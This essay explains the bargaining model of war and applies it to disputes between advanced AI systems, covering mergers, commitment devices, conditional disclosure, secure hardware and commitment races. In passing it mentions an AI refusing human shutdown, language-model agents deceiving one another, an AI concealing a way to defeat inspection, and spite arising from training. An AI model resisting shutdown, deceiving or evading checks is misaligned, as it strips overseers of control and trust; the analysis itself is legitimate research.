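# The bargaining model of war applied to conflict between AI systems

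## Why rational rivals should settle, and why they sometimes fight

Political scientists and economists use the bargaining model of war to explain why armed conflicts happen. The model treats war as a failed negotiation. Two parties want the same thing, such as a strip of territory, and they can either agree on how to divide it or fight over it. Both would lose lives, money and equipment in a fight, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. Anyone who uses the model to explain a war therefore has to explain what kept the parties from agreeing on such a division.

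In *Causes of War* (2024), a survey of the mathematical work on the subject, Baliga and Sjöström credit the economist Thomas Schelling with showing in 1960 that game theory could analyze conflicts as bargaining problems, in which the two sides share some interests and have others that conflict. Political scientists developed the idea in detail from the 1990s on. More recently, researchers who study advanced AI have used the model to ask whether AI systems with rival goals would fight, or whether systems that reason, verify and keep promises better than people do would always settle.

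The standard statement of the model is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He starts from the observation that wars are costly and yet keep recurring. Some wars happen because leaders are irrational, and some because leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon thinks both kinds of explanation matter in practice, but he sets them aside to ask why leaders would ever fight if both sides reasoned well and took the full cost of war into account.

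Whatever result a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that result without fighting. This is true even if the losses were small and the winner is delighted. Economists call this ex post inefficiency ("ex post" means "judged afterwards"). A simpler name is costly conflict, meaning a conflict for which some other available outcome would have been better for every side. Fearon thinks the usual explanation for war, that each side expects to gain more than it loses, misses this point because it covers only how the war looks beforehand. Both sides can foresee the inefficiency before the fighting starts, so both have a reason to look for a deal.

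Fearon holds the familiar explanations of war to this standard, and several fail it. One is anarchy, the absence of a world government that could punish an aggressor. Anarchy explains why a state is free to attack, but attacking is expensive, and the state could instead threaten to attack and take a deal. Another is a declining state's fear of a rising rival. The declining state may be tempted to strike while it is still strong, but the rising state has good reason to offer concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. In each case, something else must be preventing a bargain.

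### The bargaining range

Fearon's formal model represents the thing in dispute as a line from 0 to 1, with a share x going to party A and 1 − x to party B. If the dispute is over land, x is the fraction of the land that A controls. If the two fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero and in the same units as the stake. On average, A gets p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA from a war, and B gets 1 − p − cB.

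These two numbers are the sides' reservation values, the least that each will accept instead of fighting. A does better by settling when x > p − cA. B does better by settling when 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, or equivalently when x < p + cB. So both sides prefer every division between p − cA and p + cB to a war, and this interval is called the bargaining range. Since neither cost is zero, the range always has some width, which is cA + cB unless an end of the line cuts it short. The range always includes x = p, which gives each side its average winnings from a war and spares both the cost.

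Fearon measures the costs relative to the stake, so two states with little interest in an island have high cA and cB even if a fight over it would do hardly any damage. The range therefore widens when weapons become more destructive or when the prize matters less.

In his own illustration, two people can divide $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting would. The range runs from $30 to $70, and its $40 width equals their combined cost of fighting.

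Settling can be better for both sides even when one is stronger. In *Causes of War*, a university lecture, Slantchev (2005) imagines a dispute over territory worth $10 billion. A would win a war 65 percent of the time. The war would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion, so fighting is worth $4.5 billion to A and $2.5 billion to B. Both expect to gain from war, but they can gain more by settling, because their minimum demands add up to only $7 billion and leave $3 billion to share. An even split of that surplus would give A $6 billion and B $4 billion. A gets more because it would probably win. Such a settlement need not be fair in any other sense, since the threat of war shapes the terms even if nobody fights.

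### What the result assumes

Fearon names three assumptions behind this result and considers none of them especially strong.

Fearon assumes that both sides know there is a single true probability that A would win, though they may disagree about what it is. If both people in the $100 game feel certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give $80 to both. But rational opponents would realize that their estimates cannot both be right, so some division must be better for both than war, even if they don't yet know which one.

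Fearon also assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, meaning that neither prefers a gamble to a sure share equal to the gamble's average. A risk-seeking party would need something extra to give up the gamble of war, and the range of acceptable settlements could shrink to nothing. If both parties disliked risk, that range would exist even if fighting had no costs. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets that will eventually lose him his state and his regime, and doubts that many such leaders have existed.

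Finally, he assumes that the stake is divisible, so that every point on the line from 0 to 1 is a possible settlement. This looks doubtful for something like a throne. Fearon answers that parties can nearly always make a stake divisible by adding money, trading concessions on another issue, or drawing lots. He cites reports that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families and so avoided wars between them.

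Fearon states a further assumption, not on this list, in a footnote and again in his conclusion. He assumes that each side is a unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker that bears all the gains and losses of its choices. He remarks that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject. The assumption matters because a ruler who keeps the spoils and sends other people to the front loses much less from fighting than the country does, and the less a side loses from fighting, the narrower the bargaining range.

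The basic model also assumes that peace costs nothing. Real rivals may have to keep spending on arms to stay at peace, and Slantchev treats the costs of peace as a separate reason why rational states might fight.

### Three ways to miss a settlement

If a range of settlements would leave both sides better off than war, an explanation of war has to account for why they failed to reach one. Fearon finds three possible reasons that are consistent with both sides being rational.

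One reason rational rivals sometimes fight is private information, which is something one side knows about its strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. The sides could solve this by telling each other what they know, unless they have reasons to misrepresent it.

Rational rivals may also fight because of a commitment problem, in which they cannot reach a settlement both want because at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other has grounds to believe. Expecting to meet again for years doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. Neither is hiding anything, and each distrusts the other because he understands the other's motives.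 Fearon sees the same problem between states when there is a large advantage in striking first, when one side is about to grow stronger, or when the thing in dispute, such as a mountain pass, would make its owner stronger. A rising state would gladly promise not to press its future advantage, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had the advantage.

The remaining reason rivals fight is that the stake may be indivisible. If a dispute has only two or three possible outcomes, there may be none inside the bargaining range. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much, because parties have many ways to make a stake divisible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also raises the possibility that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

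A coin toss would be better for both sides than a war, but only if the loser could commit in advance to honoring the result. According to the same 2020 paper, informational and commitment problems often occur together in practice, and solving one can substitute for solving the other.

### A demand worth the risk

Private information is the mechanism that people most often mistake for simple error, so it is worth working through with numbers.

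Let the chance of victory be even (p = 0.5), and let both sides know it. A's cost of war is cA = 0.1, so A expects 0.4 from fighting. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.3. B knows which, and A knows only that the two are equally likely. Call B resolute if its cost is 0.05 and reluctant if its cost is 0.3. A resolute B expects 0.45 from war and will let A have anything up to 0.55. A reluctant B expects only 0.2 and will let A have up to 0.8. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. (When accepting and fighting are equally good, B accepts.)

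| A's demand | Resolute B | Reluctant B | A's average result | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | accepts | accepts | 0.50 | none |
| 0.55 | accepts | accepts | 0.55 | none |
| 0.70 | fights | accepts | 0.55 | one half |
| 0.80 | fights | accepts | 0.60 | one half |
| 0.90 | fights | fights | 0.40 | certain |

The most A can demand without risking war is 0.55. If A demands 0.8, a reluctant B accepts and a resolute B fights, so A gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 on average. If A is an expected utility maximizer, meaning that it weighs the value it places on each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest average, it demands 0.8 and accepts an even chance of war.

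When war occurs, it destroys 0.15 of the value at stake, and both sides would have preferred any division that gave A between 0.4 and 0.55. But A knew the odds when it took the risk, so it did not miscalculate. Slantchev stresses this difference between a mistake and a deliberate risk, and gives a similar example. In it, A faces a 30 percent chance that B is strong, and gets more on average by demanding the whole territory ($8.35 billion) than by making the safe demand ($7.5 billion).

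With the other figures unchanged, A would instead make the safe demand if it thought B more than 62.5 percent likely to be resolute, or if its own cost of war were above 0.2. Fearon proves a more general version in which B's cost could be any amount. As A raises its demand, it gains more if B accepts, but B becomes more likely to fight. The best demand balances these two effects, and it always carries some risk of war if A's own cost of war is small enough. For instance, if B's cost were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4, then under Fearon's condition A would demand 0.65 and face a 37.5 percent chance of war. If A's own cost rose to 0.4, A would demand only 0.5 and face no risk.

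The worked case also suggests why individual wars are hard to explain. A makes the same demand for the same reasons every time, and whether war follows depends on which B it happens to face. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Why asking does not work

A could try to solve this by asking its rival. Fearon points out that in 1914 German leaders could in principle have asked the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. But each side wants good terms as well as a settlement, which gives it a reason to exaggerate.

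Suppose that in the worked case B announces, before A makes its demand, "My costs are low and I will fight." If A believed this, it would demand 0.55 and leave B with 0.45. But a reluctant B, who would otherwise get 0.2, would make the same announcement to gain the extra 0.25. Since both kinds of B would make it, A learns nothing from the announcement and still demands 0.8. Game theorists call statements like this cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them, they bind nobody, and nobody can check them.

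Fearon shows that the problem is general. If different announcements led A to make different demands, every B, whatever its real costs, would choose the announcement that led to the smallest demand. So A makes the same demand regardless of what B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. His proof covers the cases in which A does not choose randomly among demands. He suspects that the result also holds when A does, but he could not prove it.

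A state can show that it is willing to fight by doing something a reluctant state would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing troops, signing an alliance or staking its leaders' political survival on a threat. Actions that raise the danger of war work well as signals, so signaling may itself make war more likely. A side may also hide information that it could prove, because revealing it would make it less useful. A general who showed the enemy a brilliant plan of attack would make a convincing case for better terms but would ruin the plan.

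How much harm private information does depends on what it is about, and Baliga and Sjöström distinguish uncertainty about costs from uncertainty about strength. In the worked case only B's cost is hidden, and everyone would accept an even split proposed by a mediator. A would get 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it expects from war, a resolute B would get 0.5 instead of 0.45, and a reluctant B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. War was possible only because A could issue an ultimatum, which is worth 0.6 to A and so is better for it than the mediator's proposal. When only costs are private, then, a better bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, provided the stronger bargainer agrees to use it.

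Hidden strength is a worse obstacle to settlement. Suppose that A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and that war would cost each side 0.1. B would win a war either 80 percent or 20 percent of the time, and A considers the two equally likely. A strong B will not accept less than 0.7. A, which would win half the time on average, will not accept less than 0.4. These demands add up to 1.1, so no single division satisfies both. A settlement would have to give a strong B more than a weak B, but then a weak B would claim to be strong unless such claims sometimes led to war. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that when the balance of power is uncertain in this way, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the sides can sign a binding treaty.

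### The question for AI agents

The mathematics doesn't require A and B to be states. Fearon notes that legal scholars explain expensive lawsuits in much the same way, with a trial in place of a war. A and B could also be two AI systems whose goals conflict and which draw on the same resources. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's analysis to this case. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better.) *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to conflict between AI and people, and argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely there.

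Private information looks like a smaller obstacle to settlement between two AIs than between states. A government cannot let a rival inspect its leaders' minds, but an AI system might be able to let a rival examine a copy of it. In the worked case, a resolute B that could prove its cost of fighting would lose nothing by doing so. A could then infer that any B that offered no proof was reluctant. It would demand 0.55 from a resolute B and 0.8 from a reluctant one, and both would accept, avoiding war. Clifton considers this kind of disclosure a reason for optimism, though he expects some causes of conflict to remain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more guarded, arguing that bargaining fails because of the parties' incentives, which more capable parties may also face.

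Applying Fearon's model to AI agents raises two questions. The first is whether his assumptions describe them: whether two AIs would agree on the odds of victory and avoid gambles, whether the things they compete for are divisible, and whether an AI system is a single decision-maker. The second is which of his three mechanisms would still operate between agents that can prove what they know and bind themselves to their promises.

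## The view that advanced AIs would settle

Some writers expect advanced AIs to settle their disputes, because capable enough machines might remove the obstacles that keep human rivals from settling. Two AIs might accurately predict the result of a war, check each other's claims, and rebuild themselves so that neither could break its promises.

The writer Scott Alexander illustrates the idea with a story about a value handshake, a proposed settlement in which rival AIs merge into or jointly build one system that serves both sets of values in agreed proportions. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, each has good reasons to avoid war. It might lose and be wiped out, or win but be too weak afterwards to resist a third party. Even preparing to fight would use up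 resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. A losing superintelligence might do enormous damage to deny its enemy the prize. And if both can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

Alexander thinks the two AIs would do better to merge than to divide the universe by treaty. If the paperclip AI had a 60 percent chance of winning, both would replace their programming with that of an agreed successor, which would aim for 60 percent paperclips and 40 percent thumbtacks. The successor could use each resource for the product it suited better, without needing to trade, and a hostile third party would face one opponent instead of two.

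The idea of merging goes back at least to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list that compares AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running an organization have aims of their own. Dai suggests that merging "might be a much more attractive option" for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both. If they could give that successor exactly the goals they agreed on, agency costs might be small. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can.

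### Bargaining and enforcement

A more careful version of the argument, from online discussions of merging, divides the problem of avoiding conflict into bargaining and enforcement. Bargaining means choosing one deal from those that neither side could improve for itself without making the other worse off. Enforcement means making sure that neither side cheats.

People who make this argument admit that bargaining is hard. They have repeatedly failed to find a fair rule for choosing among the possible deals, partly because they can't precisely distinguish bargaining from extortion. But they think enforcing a deal would be easy for AIs, which could read each other's source code or hand everything to a successor they built together.

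Enforcement matters even when both sides agree about who would win. A small country might give up land to avoid a war it would almost certainly lose, but the large country could then attack from a better position. A merger would remove this commitment problem because no separate rival would remain to grow stronger and reopen the deal.

### How a merger would work

The AIs would first estimate how a war between them would go, and each would let the other inspect enough of its code and forces to make the estimate believable. They would then negotiate how much a joint successor should care about each side's goals. They would build the successor somewhere both could watch, so that neither could secretly build in a preference for its own side.

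Next, both would gradually transfer their resources to the successor. An AI that stopped halfway would face both its old rival and a successor built to keep the deal. Finally, the two original AIs would shut down. Neither could safely go first if its rival were still strong, but by then the successor would hold nearly everything, so an AI that only pretended to shut down would have little left to fight with.

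If A has a 60 percent chance of victory and each side would lose 0.1 of the stake by fighting, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A merger that serves their goals in the proportions 60–40 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Each gains the 0.1 it would have lost by fighting, and both could gain more if the merged successor used resources more efficiently than they did.

Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 would leave both AIs better off than war, so they would still have to choose a number. They could match A's share to its 0.6 chance of victory, but the damage each side can do also affects its bargaining position. Suppose the damage from war would be only 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. War would then be worth 0.55 to A and 0.15 to B, and splitting the saved 0.3 equally would give A 0.7 and B 0.3. A could argue for this division, while B could argue for 0.6 and 0.4. If each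 committed itself to its preferred division before learning the other's demand, they might fight after all because their commitments would be incompatible.

The AIs would also need to combine their goals carefully. Let x be the share of resources that goes to paperclips, and suppose each side values every extra unit as much as the last. A successor that gave A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4 would maximize 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which equals 0.4 + 0.2x. This is largest when x = 1, so the successor would make only paperclips. B would get nothing, which is worse than the 0.3 it expects from war. The AIs could avoid this by fixing a 60–40 division of resources in the successor's design, or by drawing the weights at random so that B's goal had a 40 percent chance of winning.

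### The commitment folk theorem

Game theorists have proved results that support the optimistic view of enforcement. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) study games in which each player can choose a commitment device before play begins. The device then makes the player's move based on the opponent's device. This is a conditional commitment, a binding policy that depends on what the other side has committed to do.

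One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, but both would prefer a cooperative settlement to a bitter one. Suppose each can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only when facing another flexible lawyer. If both hire one, they reach a cooperative settlement. A spouse who switched to a tough lawyer would only make the other side's lawyer aggressive too.

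Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment device respond to the opponent's device rather than to the opponent's eventual move. In the shop example, an advertisement would then be acceptable only if it produced a definite price against every advertisement a competitor could place.

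Another of their games looks more like war. If both sides fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, both get 0. Each side does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so without commitments both fight and get 2. Suppose instead that each side submits a device that lets a shared lottery decide who gives way if the other side's device does the same, and fights otherwise. Each side then gets (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 on average. A side that submits anything else will face an opponent that fights, and will get at most 2.

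The general theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of moves. Kalai and colleagues prove that suitable devices can make any achievable pair of average payoffs the result of an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The devices are voluntary, since a player can always play the original game without one.

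The theorem assumes that both players know each other's payoffs, that their devices read each other correctly, and that neither player can escape a device after choosing it. Kalai and colleagues describe the devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether natural versions exist. Bad outcomes are also stable under their theorem, including the one in which both sides fight and get 2. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect that talking beforehand would usually help the two sides choose the same contract.

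### Disclosing secrets on conditions

The commitment folk theorem assumes that agents have no private information, but private information is one of the main causes of war in Fearon's account. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the approach to agents that do have it. These agents use devices that make conditional disclosures as well as conditional commitments, so an agent reveals private information only if the other side is bound not to misuse it.

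The condition matters when the proof of a side's strength would also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) work through such a case in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper. In the earlier example of hidden strength, B has either an 80 percent or a 20 percent chance of victory, and war costs each side 0.1. If A considers the two equally likely and offers B a share of 0.1, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 on average. Either kind of B would accept 0.7, but that would leave A with only 0.3. A therefore offers 0.1, and a strong B goes to war. Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula, A would make the same offer whenever it thought B less than 75 percent likely to be strong.

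A strong B could let A's inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defenses. A now knows only that the weak point is in one of two places, and a wrong guess would do A too much harm to justify the risk. After an inspection, A would offer 0.7 and then attack the weak point. If the attack took 0.15 from B, B would be left with 0.55. War is worth 0.7 to a strong B, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

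With conditional disclosure, B could admit the inspectors only if A had bound itself to offer B, say, 0.75 if B proved it was strong, and not to exploit the weak point. A strong B would then get 0.75 instead of 0.7, and A would get 0.25 instead of 0.1. A could still offer 0.1 to a B that proved nothing, so a weak B would be no worse off. If B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it would need no conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AIs to face the harder problem, because an AI may have to reveal its whole neural network to prove one fact about itself.

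They prove that agents with such devices always have an efficient equilibrium, meaning one that avoids costly conflict. Each device checks whether every other agent is using the agreed device. If so, it discloses its owner's private information and carries out the deal. Otherwise, it discloses nothing to the agent that deviated and punishes that agent.

The proof requires a common prior, meaning that agents' beliefs differ only because they have seen different evidence. It also requires disclosures that cannot be faked, devices that can read and bind each other, and a trustworthy random signal that everyone can see. DiGiovanni and Clifton call the result an idealized standard and say that no present AI system or human institution meets it. As in the earlier theorem, the agents would still have to coordinate on one of many possible deals.

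In this proof, the devices cooperate only with the exact devices specified in the agreement, which would be inconvenient for AIs built by different companies. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that instead simulates the other programs and cooperates if they would disclose their secrets and cooperate with it. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without checking, which eventually ends the loop. A cheater can exploit this slightly. If the chance is 1 percent, their bound implies that cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

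### How much of the machinery exists

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other. The copies could report only what the agents' devices allowed, and the box would delete everything if one tried to leak more.

Engineers have already built a simple kind of box called a trusted execution environment. It is a protected area of a computer chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models how an inventor and an investor could use one. The inventor cannot sell the idea without explaining it, but once she explains it, the investor can take it without paying. In the model, each side sends an AI agent into the protected area, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and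 the two agents bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the session.

Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $500,000 without it. The agents split the gain equally, so the inventor gets $750,000 and the investor gets $250,000. Stephenson and colleagues find that the inventor discloses everything if the secret is worth less than a security threshold. Above the threshold she discloses only part, because the reward for breaking into the hardware would exceed the expected penalty. This limit would be serious for rival AIs, because a secret that could decide a war over everything might be worth more than any penalty, and the winner might escape the penalty anyway.

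Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine generals who inspect each other's bases, negotiate based on what they saw, and then verifiably forget it. AI agents could do this if they ran on protected hardware that deleted their memories. Schlegel and Sun report that Nvidia's Hopper chips can run language models in a protected mode while losing at most 7 percent of their performance. They also list attacks that have extracted secrets from protected hardware, for example by measuring how long it takes to retrieve data.

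Even perfect hardware would prove only which program was running. To trust an AI's commitment, a rival would also have to know what the program would do, which is much harder to establish with a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained AIs could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found both cooperation and deception among language-model agents in games where players can read each other's programs.

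Testing an AI's behavior might help, but the AI could choose which tests to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then run more in private and reveal only some of the results. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by showing them selectively, the sender always does worse than if it could commit to hiding nothing. The paper is not about AI, but an AI that could test thousands of copies of itself in private would be in much the same position.

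### Objections to merging

Merging might also fail because an AI's goals may be spread throughout its neural network and mixed up with everything else it has learned, leaving no separate list to combine. Defenders of merging reply that the AIs wouldn't need to write their goals down, because they could find the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes and build a successor that maximized a weighted average of the two evaluations. They add that AIs with separable goals could merge and so outcompete those without them. This may be true in the long run, but it assumes that having separable goals doesn't make an AI much less capable and that AIs that can't merge don't fight in the meantime. The way people design AIs might also prevent some mergers. An AI that allows people to shut it down could not merge with one that refuses unless one of them gave up its position.

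Another objection is that proving an advantage can eliminate it. If A wants a larger share because it has a secret weapon, B will ask for proof, which may show B how to defend itself. Proponents of the view answer with a form of conditional disclosure, in which B first binds itself to give A a larger share if an agreed check confirms the claim. This protects the details of the weapon, but B still learns from the claim that there is something to look for. Stephenson and colleagues make a similar point about the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, arguing that simply announcing a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programs avoid dead ends.

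The problem is worst if A's secret advantage is a way to defeat the inspection. The AIs would have to trust the secure box before they used it, and an AI that had found a flaw in the box would have a strong incentive to keep it secret and enter.

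## The view that costly conflict survives perfect rationality

Clifton argued in 2022 that AIs could end up in costly conflict even if inspections work, nobody cheats, and the AIs can bind themselves to any deal. An expected utility maximizer can be wrong about its rival, so two such agents can both choose rationally and still fight.

Fearon assumed that rational parties would settle if nothing prevented it. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximizes its own expected utility, so he has to explain more kinds of failure than Fearon did. He lists six causes. The first four can operate in equilibrium, where each agent knows how the other will play (apart from any secrets) and responds as well as it can. The last two operate only if at least one agent misjudges its rival.

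| Cause of costly conflict | Possible in equilibrium? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that an agent can't or won't disclose | Yes | A makes a demand that pays on average, and a resolute B rejects it |
| No means of making a binding promise | Yes | A state attacks a rival that is about to outgrow it |
| An indivisible stake and no means of drawing lots | Yes | Two countries want the same holy site |
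| Agents settle on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Yes | Two hunters chase hares because each expects the other to, though together they could catch a stag |
| Miscoordination | No | Two drivers race toward each other, each expecting the other to swerve |
| Fear of rivals that punish cooperation | No | An agent refuses to cooperate because it thinks its rival punishes anyone who offers to |

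Clifton considers two of these unlikely. Agents that coordinate well enough to reach an equilibrium would probably find a good one, and few agents would have reason to expect punishment for offering to cooperate. But expected utility maximization alone doesn't rule out either.

The earlier example, in which a B that offers no proof must be reluctant, extends to many levels of strength. Once the strongest agents prove their strength, the next strongest gain by proving that they aren't weaker still, and so on until no agent gains by hiding its strength. This fails when the proof would also expose a weakness. Agents can avoid that problem by disclosing conditionally, so Clifton concludes that if agents still keep secrets and fight, they must be unable to do so.

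Some agents may not mind conflict. A spiteful agent gains from its rival's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than its preferred deal. Clifton thinks preferences strong enough to make war costless are unlikely, but milder versions narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B have even chances in a war that would cost each of them 0.1 of the stake. Without spite, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both. If each subtracts half of the other's winnings from its own, the range shrinks to about 0.47 to 0.53. Risk-seeking preferences can have a similar effect. Clifton warns that training could produce spite by accident, since an AI that developers select for beating its opponents has reason to give up some of its own score to lower theirs.

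### Is the list complete?

Clifton argues informally that rational agents end up in costly conflict only if they lack some ability or settle on a bad equilibrium. The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues shows that agents without private information have an efficient equilibrium if they can make conditional commitments and share a lottery. If all their equilibria are wasteful, they must lack one of these abilities. Agents with private information and the same abilities have an efficient equilibrium if they can also disclose that information conditionally. When they don't have one, something must be blocking disclosure. If an efficient equilibrium exists but the agents still fight in equilibrium, they have settled on a bad one.

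That leaves agents that are not in equilibrium. Either each agent chose a policy that belongs to some efficient equilibrium but the policies are incompatible, or at least one agent chose a policy that belongs to no efficient equilibrium. These two cases cover every possibility, but Clifton asserts without argument that fear of punishment is the only reason an agent able to make conditional commitments would choose a policy of the second kind.

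The step about secrets has a bigger gap, because the theorem behind it assumes a common prior. Two agents with different priors could show each other all their information, still disagree about who would win, and end up in a costly conflict. No cause on the list clearly describes this.

Clifton is also inconsistent about indivisible stakes. He lists them as a cause of costly conflict, but says in a footnote that a war over one isn't inefficient. The list fits his definition better, because whichever country wins the holy site, both would have been better off if the loser had handed it over without a fight. The footnote is right only if we judge the war beforehand, when neither country would give up the site for nothing.

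### Demands that clash

For advanced AIs, the important additional cause of conflict is miscoordination, especially incompatible commitments, which are binding demands that cannot all be met. Better commitment technology does not remove them.

Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of some resource, and each must bind itself to a policy before learning what the other has chosen. A hard agent demands 60 and fights if it doesn't get them. A modest agent accepts an equal split, or 40 if its rival is hard. Each agent's result depends on both choices:

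| | Rival is modest | Rival is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is modest | 50 | 40 |
| Agent is hard | 60 | 20 |

Let q be the probability an agent assigns to its rival being modest. The hard policy has an expected payoff of 60q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 40q, and the modest policy has 50q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 10q. The hard policy is better when 30q > 20, so an agent that is more than two-thirds sure its rival is modest should be hard. If two agents are each 80 percent sure, each expects 52 from the hard policy and 48 from the modest one. Both choose to be hard, so they fight and get 20 each, whereas two modest agents would have got 50 each.

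Neither agent reasoned badly, and both may be right about AIs in general. If four in five rivals make modest demands, a policy of making hard demands is worthwhile on average, even though two agents with that policy will occasionally meet. Neither agent has private information about its strength that it could reveal, and firmer commitments would only make it more certain that neither could back down.

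Conditional commitments don't necessarily help either. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show this with two AI assistants that are arranging a meeting for their employers. Each employer values a different one of three time slots at 3 and the other two at 1. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting, which is worth 0 to both employers.

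Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's program. A flexible program demands its employer's favorite slot, but accepts a different one if the other program has locked it in. So the best response to a flexible program is to lock in your own employer's favorite slot. If each assistant thinks the other's program is probably flexible, both lock in and the employers never meet.

An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the two demands turned out to clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, explains in its 2026 research agenda that an AI might reject this idea because a rival that knew about the promise could demand more at no risk. Clifton is more hopeful about a series of fallbacks, in which agents whose first commitments clash move to a second round of bargaining governed by further commitments, and then to a third if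 necessary. But both agents would have to build in these fallbacks, and they might disagree about the terms.

### Commitment races

Each agent also has a reason to commit early. An agent that learns its rival has locked in the hard policy does best to give way and take 40 instead of fighting for 20. So each agent wants its rival to learn of its commitment before the rival commits. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares this to the game of Chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which need not match the chronological order of events.

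Agents risk committing before they have thought enough. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AGIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

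These standards can give different results even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, both get nothing if they fight, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could get, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. Suppose that before they meet, A commits to fight for its share under the second standard and B commits to fight for its share under the first. A then demands 67 and B demands 50, which is more than the 100 available, so they go to war, although each meant only to defend itself against unfair demands.

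People rarely race to make binding commitments before others do, but Kokotajlo sees several reasons why AIs might do it more. An AI could make a lifelong commitment by editing its code, and might more easily convince others that the commitment was real. It might also care less about its reputation if it didn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. Kokotajlo is not certain the problem is big, and he thinks agents would weigh the benefits of committing early against those of learning more first. But he claims the race would push them to commit sooner than would be best for them all.

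### Why capable AIs might lack the remedies

Disclosure and binding promises could still prevent conflicts caused by private information and commitment problems. Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might lack these remedies when they need them.

The first is competitive pressure. Several AGIs might emerge at about the same time, unable to see inside one another. Each could design a more transparent successor, but this might take time and resources that its rivals were spending on gaining power. An AGI that stopped to make itself trustworthy could fall too far behind to defend itself.

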